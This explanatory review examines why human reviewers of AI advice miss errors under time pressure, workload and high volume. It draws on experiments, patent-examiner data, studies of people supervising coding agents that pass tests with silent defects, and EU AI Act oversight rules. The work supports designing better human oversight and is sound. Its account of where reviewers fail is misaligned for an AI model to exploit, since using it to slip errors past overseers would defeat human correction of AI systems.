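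During the first answer, a cap of electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity. Slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen with mental demand, and alpha waves further back tend to weaken, so the researchers calculated:

workload index = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power

The researchers used this index to sort each person's trials into high-workload and low-workload groups. For the photographs they had chosen as easy or hard, the sorting matched the intended difficulty 79% of the time.

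The odds of resisting wrong advice (relative self-reliance) on high-workload decisions were about a tenth of those on low-workload decisions (odds ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, if people resisted 80% of wrong recommendations at low workload, that ratio would imply 29% at high workload. They did not accept significantly more right advice, however, so they hadn't simply decided to trust the AI on hard pictures. Heatmaps showing which part of the picture had influenced the AI made no significant difference.

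Part of the fall may come from how the researchers adapted the measure to four options. They counted a switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer as over-reliance, but left out trials where the participant kept a wrong answer. For example, suppose a participant gets 100 wrong recommendations that differ from her first answers, and switches 30% of the time whether her first answer was right or wrong. If 90 of her first answers were right, she keeps 63 right answers and switches 30 times, so her score is 63 of the 93 counted trials, or 68%. If only 50 were right, her score is 35 of 65, or 54%, although she is no more willing to switch. The odds ratio in this example is about 0.56, so the scoring rule could explain some of the observed effect but probably not all of it.

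Errors went with low load in the prescribing experiment and high load in the EEG experiment. The timing of the measurement explains much of this difference. In the prescribing experiment, a student's load included whatever checking she did, so a low figure could mean that she had skipped it. In the EEG experiment, load was measured before there was any advice to check, and a high figure mostly meant that the picture was hard to recognise. The EEG participants had no extra task, so we can't tell whether they followed bad advice because their minds were busy or because they didn't know what was in the picture.

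### Harder tasks and better aids

*Leaving money on the table* (2025), a signal-detection experiment with 127 people, found a different problem, that people underuse good advice when a task is hard. Participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without a diagnostic aid. Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between participants. The researchers compared each group's accuracy with the best possible from combining their own judgement with the aid's. Every group fell short, most of all when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable.

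A likely reason comes from Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, who tested a model in which people do shift their response criterion towards the aid's diagnosis, but not far enough. The size of the ideal shift follows from standard signal detection theory. If signals are present half the time:

best shift = ln[r ÷ (1 − r)] ÷ d′

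Here r is the aid's accuracy and d′ is the person's own sensitivity to the signal, which is lower in harder tasks. The shift is in standard deviations of the person's evidence. The values below are illustrative and assume that the aid's errors are independent of the person's:

| Person's sensitivity (d′) | Aid's accuracy | Best shift | Wrong diagnoses that an ideal user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
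| 2 (easier task) | 70% | 0.42 | 28% |
| 2 (easier task) | 90% | 1.10 | 54% |
| 1 (harder task) | 70% | 0.85 | 64% |
| 1 (harder task) | 90% | 2.20 | 96% |

Someone who always shifts their criterion by 0.4 is close to ideal when the aid is mediocre and the task is easy, but far from ideal when the aid is good and the task is hard.

Difficulty can therefore increase over-reliance without any lapse in judgement. With the 90% accurate aid, a person who uses it as well as possible would accept 54% of its errors on the easier task and 96% on the harder one. The EEG participants partly fit this pattern. On high-workload decisions they accepted many more wrong recommendations, but their final answers were less accurate than the AI's, so they would have scored higher by always following it.

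Cao's trial, registered in August 2026, has no results yet. Each participant will do eight reasoning tasks. If the tasks divide evenly, this will give about 1,200 answers for each combination of easy or difficult task and right or wrong advice. The main outcome is whether the answer is right, and participants also rate their confidence. Accuracy will almost certainly be lowest on difficult tasks with wrong advice. Measuring how much of that is due to the advice would also require answers given before participants see the advice, or trials without advice, and the registration describes neither.

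### When rejecting advice takes extra work

Reviewers often have more to do if they reject a recommendation than if they accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 online participants. Participants saw tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's values themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

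Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer values. They missed more of the AI's errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent.

This looks like a change in the response criterion, and a simple calculation shows why one would expect it. Suppose a participant values a right decision at 1 point, whichever way it goes, and feels the work of typing as a cost of k points. If p is the probability she gives to the AI being wrong, she should flag the value only when:

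p > (1 + k) ÷ 2

If there is no penalty for typing, she flags anything she thinks is more likely wrong than right, but if the penalty is 0.2 points, she needs to be 60% sure it's wrong. The penalty can therefore make her let more errors through even if she is just as good as before at telling right values from wrong ones.

A memory load works differently because a participant has to remember the digits whichever answer she gives, so the load itself doesn't favor acceptance. If it interferes with reading the table, it should lower her sensitivity, causing her to miss more errors and raise more false alarms. Typing the right value may instead increase sensitivity slightly, because she has to find that value first and may discover that the AI was correct.

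The same experiment illustrates difficulty that extra effort can't remove. Participants caught 82% of errors where the AI had garbled the digits and about 77% where it had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category, and catching either kind takes only care. They caught 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, which were printed on the screen but took some understanding. In one table the AI's value was right, but only people who understood two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity could confirm it, and 21% of participants accepted it. Participants spent about the same time on wrong values as on right ones, 54 and 55 seconds on average, so the errors do not seem to have slowed them down.

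A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not measurably improve performance. Participants also treated the AI's later values much the same whether its first three were right or wrong, although Swaroop and colleagues had avoided early errors in the alien clinic for fear of putting people off. Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus or the early errors. Among the many participants Beck and colleagues had surveyed a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors.

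An experimenter could separate the effort of rejecting advice from the effects of load by making everyone type the value they believe is right, whether or not they agree with the AI. Agreeing and disagreeing would then take equal work. Otherwise, reluctance to fill in a box may look like trust in the AI, and a time limit would make the problem worse because typing takes longer than accepting. The prescribing software had this imbalance. A student who obeyed an alert only had to remove the medicine, but one who overrode it had to enter a reason, so some of those who left out a safe medicine may have been avoiding the extra step.

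## Can the way advice is shown protect a hurried reviewer?

An employer who can't give reviewers more time can still change what they see on the screen. The software could show more of the AI's reasoning, cut the explanation to a few words, hold back the recommendation until the reviewer asks for it, or require her to answer a question before accepting it. But most experiments on these designs let people work at their own pace, and a design that helps them may fail for a reviewer who has no time to use it.

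### Showing how the system reached its advice

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, did set a time limit. In their experiment, people checking automated advice about unmanned vehicles noticed fewer errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, meaning how much people could see of how the system reached its advice.

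Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) describe a version of the task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Participants compare two vehicles using scores for arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Each mission gives these scores different weights, and conditions such as rain along a route can change the scores. The automated aid recommends the wrong vehicle on 20% of missions because it overlooks a condition or miscalculates its effect. Low transparency shows participants how the aid weighted the three scores, and high transparency adds bar graphs of how it calculated each one. If it overlooked rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph, so participants can spot the mistake by comparing the two.

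High transparency made participants more accurate overall but didn't reduce the harm from time pressure. Time pressure also increased the workload they reported. Transparency could still help people in a hurry. For example, if the shorter time limit lowered accuracy from 85% to 75% with low transparency and from 90% to 80% with high transparency, the drop would be 10 points in both cases, but hurried people would still be 5 points more accurate with high transparency.

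The improvement may not come from catching more errors, though. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments on vehicle tasks, high transparency led people to accept more of the right advice but not to reject more of the wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the advice with a calculator at a financial penalty. Greater transparency made them check less often and did not make their decisions more accurate. Perhaps a visible calculation looks convincing enough that people don't feel the need to check it.

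Extra information doesn't always slow people down. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload when transparency was high, though the study did not vary time pressure. A review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes mixed results, including one experiment in which extra text seems to have raised workload. The format probably matters, since comparing two bars takes less time than reading a paragraph.

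### Holding the advice back

Tatasciore and colleagues also let 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another choose when to see the high-transparency display. The researchers expected people to study information more carefully if they had asked for it. Students chose the display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. But having the choice did not improve their accuracy. The students had at least 24 seconds to decide, so it is unclear whether people with 12 seconds would choose the display more or less often.

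Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, tested withholding the AI's recommendation until people asked for it. In three experiments without a time limit, people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately on half the trials and could press a key to see it on the rest, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar in both conditions. People who asked for the verdict tended to follow it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed its corrections.

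In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, but on half the trials they had to ask to see a score for how similar the AI had rated the faces. They asked for the score on 12% of trials when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong, so their doubts had some basis. But because the AI was rarely wrong, the verdict was right about 88% of the times they asked. They were less likely to follow a verdict after asking for the score, which lowered their accuracy when the verdict was right.

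The third experiment, with 86 people, compared showing the verdict immediately with showing it only if it contradicted the person's first answer. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of trials behind them:

| | Verdict shown immediately | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the AI was wrong | 258 | 258 |
| First answer matched the AI's error, so no verdict appeared | – | 66 |
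| Right first answer given up after the verdict | – | 31 |
| Final answers that matched the AI's error | 73 (28%) | 97 (38%) |
| Final answers that were wrong when the AI was right | 192 of 3,182 (6.0%) | 138 of 3,182 (4.3%) |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues count only the 31 abandoned answers as over-reliance, which fell by that measure. But they acknowledge that more of the AI's errors went uncorrected in total because of the 66 silent agreements. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs, but when the AI was wrong, people did significantly better if they saw the verdict immediately.

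In a two-way choice, showing the AI's verdict only when it disagrees with a reviewer's first answer can't help her catch an AI error. If her first answer is right, the wrong verdict can only lead her to change it. If she has made the same error as the AI, nothing prompts her to look again. Time pressure would probably make these shared errors more common. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a pair of faces for two seconds gave a wrong first answer on about 59% of the trials where the AI was wrong. With this design, they would not have seen a verdict on those trials. The same figure for Kokje and colleagues' unhurried participants was 26%, although they judged different faces.

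The design does save time, because the verdict appeared on only 15% of trials and people made a single decision on the rest. It may suit an organisation that wants high overall accuracy from an accurate AI, but not one that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis interrupts a hasty judgement. Requiring people to give their own answer first is one such step, and Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people over-relied less when they had to do this. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which a group of forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations immediately. According to Ghosh, Sarkar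 and colleagues (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on AI-written plans. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained an error, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

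People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. This difference was statistically significant (corrected p = .008), and the published effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group that answered no questions, so these results don't establish that forcing people to think reduced over-reliance.

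A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It estimates accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group and 52% in the group without questions. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally reversed the coding of right and wrong answers, since the differences between tasks are also reversed. The corrected result would favour the assumptions question, but the evidence would still be mixed. One test of the difference between the two groups gives p = .002, while another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives p = .33.

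Average workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .39). Participants gave NASA-TLX ratings for each whole task, so the ratings could easily miss the effect of a brief question. The longest task had 944 words of source material and a 651-word draft, which would take more than six and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A 15-second question would add 4% to that reading time, but 38% to a 40-second review. Participants also had no time limit, and Ghosh and colleagues note that time pressure at work could strengthen or weaken the effects.

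An employer also can't choose the best question by asking reviewers what helps. Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but those who answered both did not catch significantly more errors than anyone else.

### Giving people less to read

The opposite approach is to make advice quicker to take in. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested very short explanations on a simulated smartwatch. Their 44 participants watched 30-second videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, then accepted or dismissed an AI's suggested action on the device, such as opening an app. They saw the suggestion alone, with a paragraph of explanation, or with four icons and short labels for the wearer's goal, activity, location and the object in use. In a fourth condition, the icons appeared automatically when the AI's confidence was low, and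 otherwise participants had to press a button to see them.

The paragraph added about 4.6 seconds to each decision compared with no explanation, and the icons added about 1.9 seconds. The icons also took less mental effort to read. Showing them automatically only when confidence was low added about 2.7 seconds, so it did not save time compared with always showing them.

People accepted about 7 percentage points more suggestions with the icons than with no explanation or with the paragraph. But the published analysis does not separate good suggestions from bad ones, so the icons may have helped people recognise good suggestions or made all of them more persuasive. Wang and colleagues suspect that people had less time to overthink and relied on the icons, and warn that the resulting trust may be superficial.

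This experiment had no time limit either. Short explanations should leave a hurried reviewer more time to check the evidence, but if they also make the advice more convincing, she may not use that time. To find out, researchers would have to set a time limit and include suggestions they knew to be wrong.

### When is an extra 15 seconds worth it?

Suppose a reviewer has 40 seconds per item and a forcing question takes up 15 of them. Without the question, she properly checks half the items and accepts the rest without looking. When she does check, assume that her chance of noticing an error after t seconds is:

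chance of noticing = 1 − e^(−t/30)

Each extra second helps, but a little less than the one before. She notices 74% of errors in 40 seconds and 57% in 25. Without the question, she therefore catches half of 74%, or 37%, of the AI's errors. With it, she has to check at least 65% of items to catch as many. The required share depends heavily on how much time she has:

| Time per item | Errors noticed when she checks, no question | Errors noticed when she checks, with question | Share of items she must check to break even |
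|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 49% | 15% | Impossible |
| 30 s | 63% | 39% | 80% |
| 40 s | 74% | 57% | 65% |
| 80 s | 93% | 89% | 53% |

With 80 seconds per item, the question helps overall even if it makes the reviewer only slightly more diligent, but with 20 seconds, it does harm even if it makes her check everything. It could therefore reduce over-reliance in an unhurried experiment and increase it in a rushed workplace.

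The question's effect also depends on how careful the reviewer already is. At 40 seconds per item, a reviewer who already checks more than 77% of items would catch fewer errors with the question than without it, because having less time to check would make her miss more errors than she could catch by checking more items.

In these figures, the question only adds delay. If answering it makes her examine the evidence, so that 10 of the 15 seconds count as checking, the break-even share at 40 seconds falls from 65% to 53%. A question about the X-ray is therefore a better use of her time than a compulsory pause. But if the question leads her to reject more recommendations, and she has to type a correction for each one, it adds more than 15 seconds.

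A 60-word explanation takes a hurried reviewer about 15 seconds to read, and she may not check the case any more carefully afterwards. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the time limit clearly harmed people's use of advice only in the group that received written explanations from ChatGPT.

The employer could instead allow 55 seconds per item, which would reduce the reviewer's output from 90 items an hour to about 65. If the other 25 went out without review, she would have to check 69% of the items she reviewed to catch as many errors as before.

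Asking the question on only some items would take less time. If it appeared only when the reviewer and the AI disagreed, and disagreements were as common as in Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, it would take an average of 2.3 seconds per item. But it would never appear when she and the AI had made the same mistake. Asking it when the AI's confidence is low could catch some of those cases, if low confidence is a good sign of error. In a small check of 27 videos, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between their system's confidence and human ratings of how likely its suggestions were to be right. A reviewer who saw the question only on low-confidence items would have more time for the others, but nothing would prompt her to look for errors the AI made with high confidence.

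## How far do laboratory results carry over to rushed reviewers at work?

Whether a forcing question is worth the 15 seconds it takes depends on how reviewers behave at work, but most of the evidence comes from volunteers in short experiments. Reviewers at work usually face a queue rather than a countdown timer. They may have years of experience, their AI system is right most of the time, and a missed error may harm someone. Some of these differences probably make experiments overstate the problem, while others make them understate it.

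### Countdowns and queues

In an experiment, a countdown gives every case the same few seconds. A reviewer working through a queue can hurry through easy cases and save time for hard ones, so she might make fewer mistakes in the same total time. But she has to know which cases need more time, and a plausible AI error can look like an easy case. In face matching, a limit on total time can harm performance more than a limit on each trial.

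The best workplace evidence comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office, though it doesn't involve AI recommendations. Examiners there search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The office allots hours per application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and checks every two weeks whether examiners are meeting their quotas. Each promotion to a higher grade cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

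Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications. An examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on the method of analysis. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which are slow because they often require piecing together several documents. The patents they granted were less likely to have matching grants from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

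Besides changing the hours, the last two promotions let examiners sign off on more of their own work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, and they did not keep rising with the pay increases that examiners receive within a grade. The study has no independent record of which patents were invalid, so it can't measure how often examiners missed errors. It is still good evidence that professionals check less when they have less time, even when they can choose how to divide it between cases.

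Patent law also makes acceptance the default. An examiner who can't state a ground for rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time favours the applicant. Many AI review tools similarly favour acceptance, since rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. There is little reason to think that countdown experiments overstate the problem for jobs like these.

### A short session or months of practice

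Most volunteers are new to the task, and practice should help them. Patent examiners' grant rates eventually fell as they spent more years at the same grade, and Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the examiners were learning to build better rejections. In this respect, experiments with novices probably overstate how much trained reviewers struggle.

But people may also get used to accepting what an AI tells them. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether the long series of similar trials in most experiments causes over-reliance by itself. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. One prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten sessions of five on their phones,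 at least an hour apart. Half of each group also saw highlights on the words that led to the AI's prediction.

According to the published regression, over-reliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last in three of the four groups, and fell slightly in the fourth, which had short sessions and no highlights. In the single-session groups, the time per biography fell from about 25 seconds to about 11. Practice could explain the extra speed, but it can't easily explain why people accepted more wrong predictions.

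If tedium caused the rise in over-reliance, short sessions should have reduced it. Participants' overall rates did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = .21). A second analysis suggested more over-reliance with short sessions, but it treated ten results from the same dozen or so people as independent. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short format may have been just as tedious. The researchers leave open whether long experiments cause the rise or people come to trust an AI over time.

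Whether tedium or growing trust causes over-reliance in experiments matters most for people who use AI occasionally. If tedium is the cause, experiments that show 50 recommendations in a row overstate over-reliance in a doctor who sees three a day. A 20-minute session probably understates it in a content moderator, who faces long series every day. If growing trust is the cause, experiments could understate the problem for both.

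Months of relying on an AI may also weaken the skills needed to check it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence of this loss of skill and of "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI's actions stop paying attention to them. Their position paper doesn't measure how quickly a reviewer's ability to catch errors declines.

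### Short labels or long code

In most of the experiments, people judge a label, a number or a short statement. At work, people increasingly have to check whole documents or programs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw a programming agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic checks in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but was wrong. One silent defect was that the program ignored refunds it should have subtracted from a customer's bill.

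The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code. But they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. To find the billing error, someone had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

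Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find defects, but they also needed time to fix what they found. The researchers did not vary the time available and describe no time limit, so the study does not test time pressure, but it does show how much people can miss in long AI outputs even without a deadline.

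Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or approved the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it. Others skimmed the changes, and some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. One reason was the volume of code. These interviews don't test time pressure either, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company. But they suggest that developers at work use the same weak checks as the participants in the programming experiment.

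Experiments with short labels therefore probably understate how many errors people miss in long outputs. A hurried reader can take in a one-word label but has to choose which parts of a long program to read. The evidence is indirect, because neither study compared long outputs with short ones.

### Frequent errors or rare ones

AI errors are usually much rarer at work than in experiments, and a reviewer who expects few errors needs stronger evidence before she rejects anything. Signal detection theory gives the best cut-off for someone who wants as many right answers as possible:

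best cut-off = d′ ÷ 2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and d′ is her sensitivity. The cut-off is the strength of evidence she should require, in standard deviations above what a typical right recommendation produces. With a d′ of 1.5 throughout, the results are:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones she rejects | Right ones she rejects |
|---|---|---|
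| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 43% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The same person, with the same skill, catches 77% of errors in the first case and 1% in the last. To keep catching 77% when errors are rare, she would have to consider a missed error 99 times as bad as a needless rejection. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she would then catch about eight of the ten errors but also reject about 225 correct recommendations, more than a reviewer in a hurry has time to investigate.

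People tend to miss rare targets in visual searches, as Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded reviewers. The programming experiment may show a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence that vigilance can fade after a single success. Experiments with frequent errors probably understate the share of errors that reviewers miss at work, even though a more accurate AI makes fewer errors to miss.

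Where an AI raises many false alarms, overload can have the opposite effect, as people learn to ignore alerts, including real ones. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite an industry report in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. An experiment that measures only how often people accept an AI's errors would miss this problem.

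### Small payments or real consequences

Participants in the biography experiment received a €10 voucher, and the most accurate could win another €5. Someone whose mistake could harm a patient has a much stronger reason to be careful. One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that she would check more if the work were serious. The developers made a similar distinction. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

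This suggests that experiments overstate the problem, but the evidence is people's own accounts of how careful they are. In the experiment with emissions reports, a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference, although the bonus was small. The patent examiners had their careers at stake and still granted more patents when they had less time.

Employers may also reward speed more reliably than accuracy. The patent office checks output every two weeks but looks for errors in only part of an examiner's work. A manager can see at once that a reviewer has fallen behind, while a missed error may surface months later or never. Laboratory results probably overstate the problem where reviewers will learn of their mistakes and have to answer for them, but the consequences reviewers face at work could make it worse where employers mainly count finished cases.

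### Is there enough time to check everything?

An employer can estimate whether reviewers have enough time without running an experiment. Naito expresses the requirement as a throughput condition:

items × minutes needed per item ≤ reviewer minutes available

Suppose a company has three reviewers who can each spend six hours a day checking code, or 1,080 minutes in total. Its programming agents produce 150 changes a day. If a proper check takes 10.8 minutes, the average for caught defects in the programming experiment, checking every change would take 1,620 minutes. The reviewers have time to properly check only 100 of the 150.

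If the reviewers spend 5.8 minutes on each change, as participants did when they missed the defect, they can approve all 150 in 870 minutes and have three and a half hours left between them. The company's records would show that people had reviewed every change.

The reviewers could also spend 7.2 minutes on every change. This would catch more errors than checking 100 properly and skipping 50 at random if the shorter check catches more than two thirds as many errors per change as the full one. If a full check catches 80% of errors, for example, the shorter one has to catch more than 53%. That may be impossible if reviewers need most of that time to understand what the code is meant to do.

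Revisions add to reviewers' work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review code again each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts. If a quarter of the 150 changes are revised once, and each revision needs another full check, the company needs 2,025 minutes.

The number of minutes needed per item is the hard quantity to estimate. The 10.8 minutes in this example include working with the agent and fixing the defect, and most participants still missed defects. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and suggests estimating capacity from an institution's own records, by finding the workload at which reviewers start to make more errors. An employer could also occasionally insert known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch.

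Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if AI keeps increasing the volume of work. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito applies this argument to places like patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material. A hospital with a fixed staff and a stable number of patients may be able to keep up.

### When hurried acceptance raises accuracy

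A reviewer who always accepts the AI's answer can get more answers right than one who tries to check, as in the earlier X-ray example. Suppose an AI makes 30 errors in 1,000 decisions between two options, and a hurried reviewer overrules it 60 times, correcting 15 errors but overturning 45 right answers. She ends up with 60 errors, twice as many as the AI alone. An employer who cares only about the number of right answers might therefore do without a reviewer.

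This argument is strong when all errors do about the same harm and the AI's accuracy is known and stable. It is weaker when the 15 errors she corrected would have done more harm than the 45 she introduced. It also doesn't account for how her disagreements could help the employer notice that the AI has become less accurate. If the AI started making 100 errors in 1,000 and she kept overruling right and wrong answers at her current rates, she would overrule it about 92 times instead of 60. That increase could prompt someone to investigate, but it would not appear if she accepted everything.

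Naito answers that the total number of harmful errors matters more than the error rate when errors can do severe harm. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, the agency makes 1.5 times as many harmful approvals. But it may also approve about three times as many good applications. The extra harm could easily outweigh this benefit for medicines with dangerous side effects, but it might not for routine permits.

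### What European law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or lending. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so high average accuracy is not enough by itself. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

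- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is working abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. It does require oversight measures to suit the system's risks and context of use, and one could argue that a reviewer with ten seconds can't interpret a complicated output correctly. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time, but the law doesn't specify this. A company could therefore provide training and an override button while setting a quota that leaves no time to use either. Mitchell and colleagues make the broader criticism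 that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems concerned. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed the deadline for eight categories of high-risk use to 2 December 2027 but did not change the oversight requirements.

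The law is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person may catch an error that the first one missed, but the rule also doubles the reviewer time needed per match, so each person has half as long to check it unless the employer adds staff.
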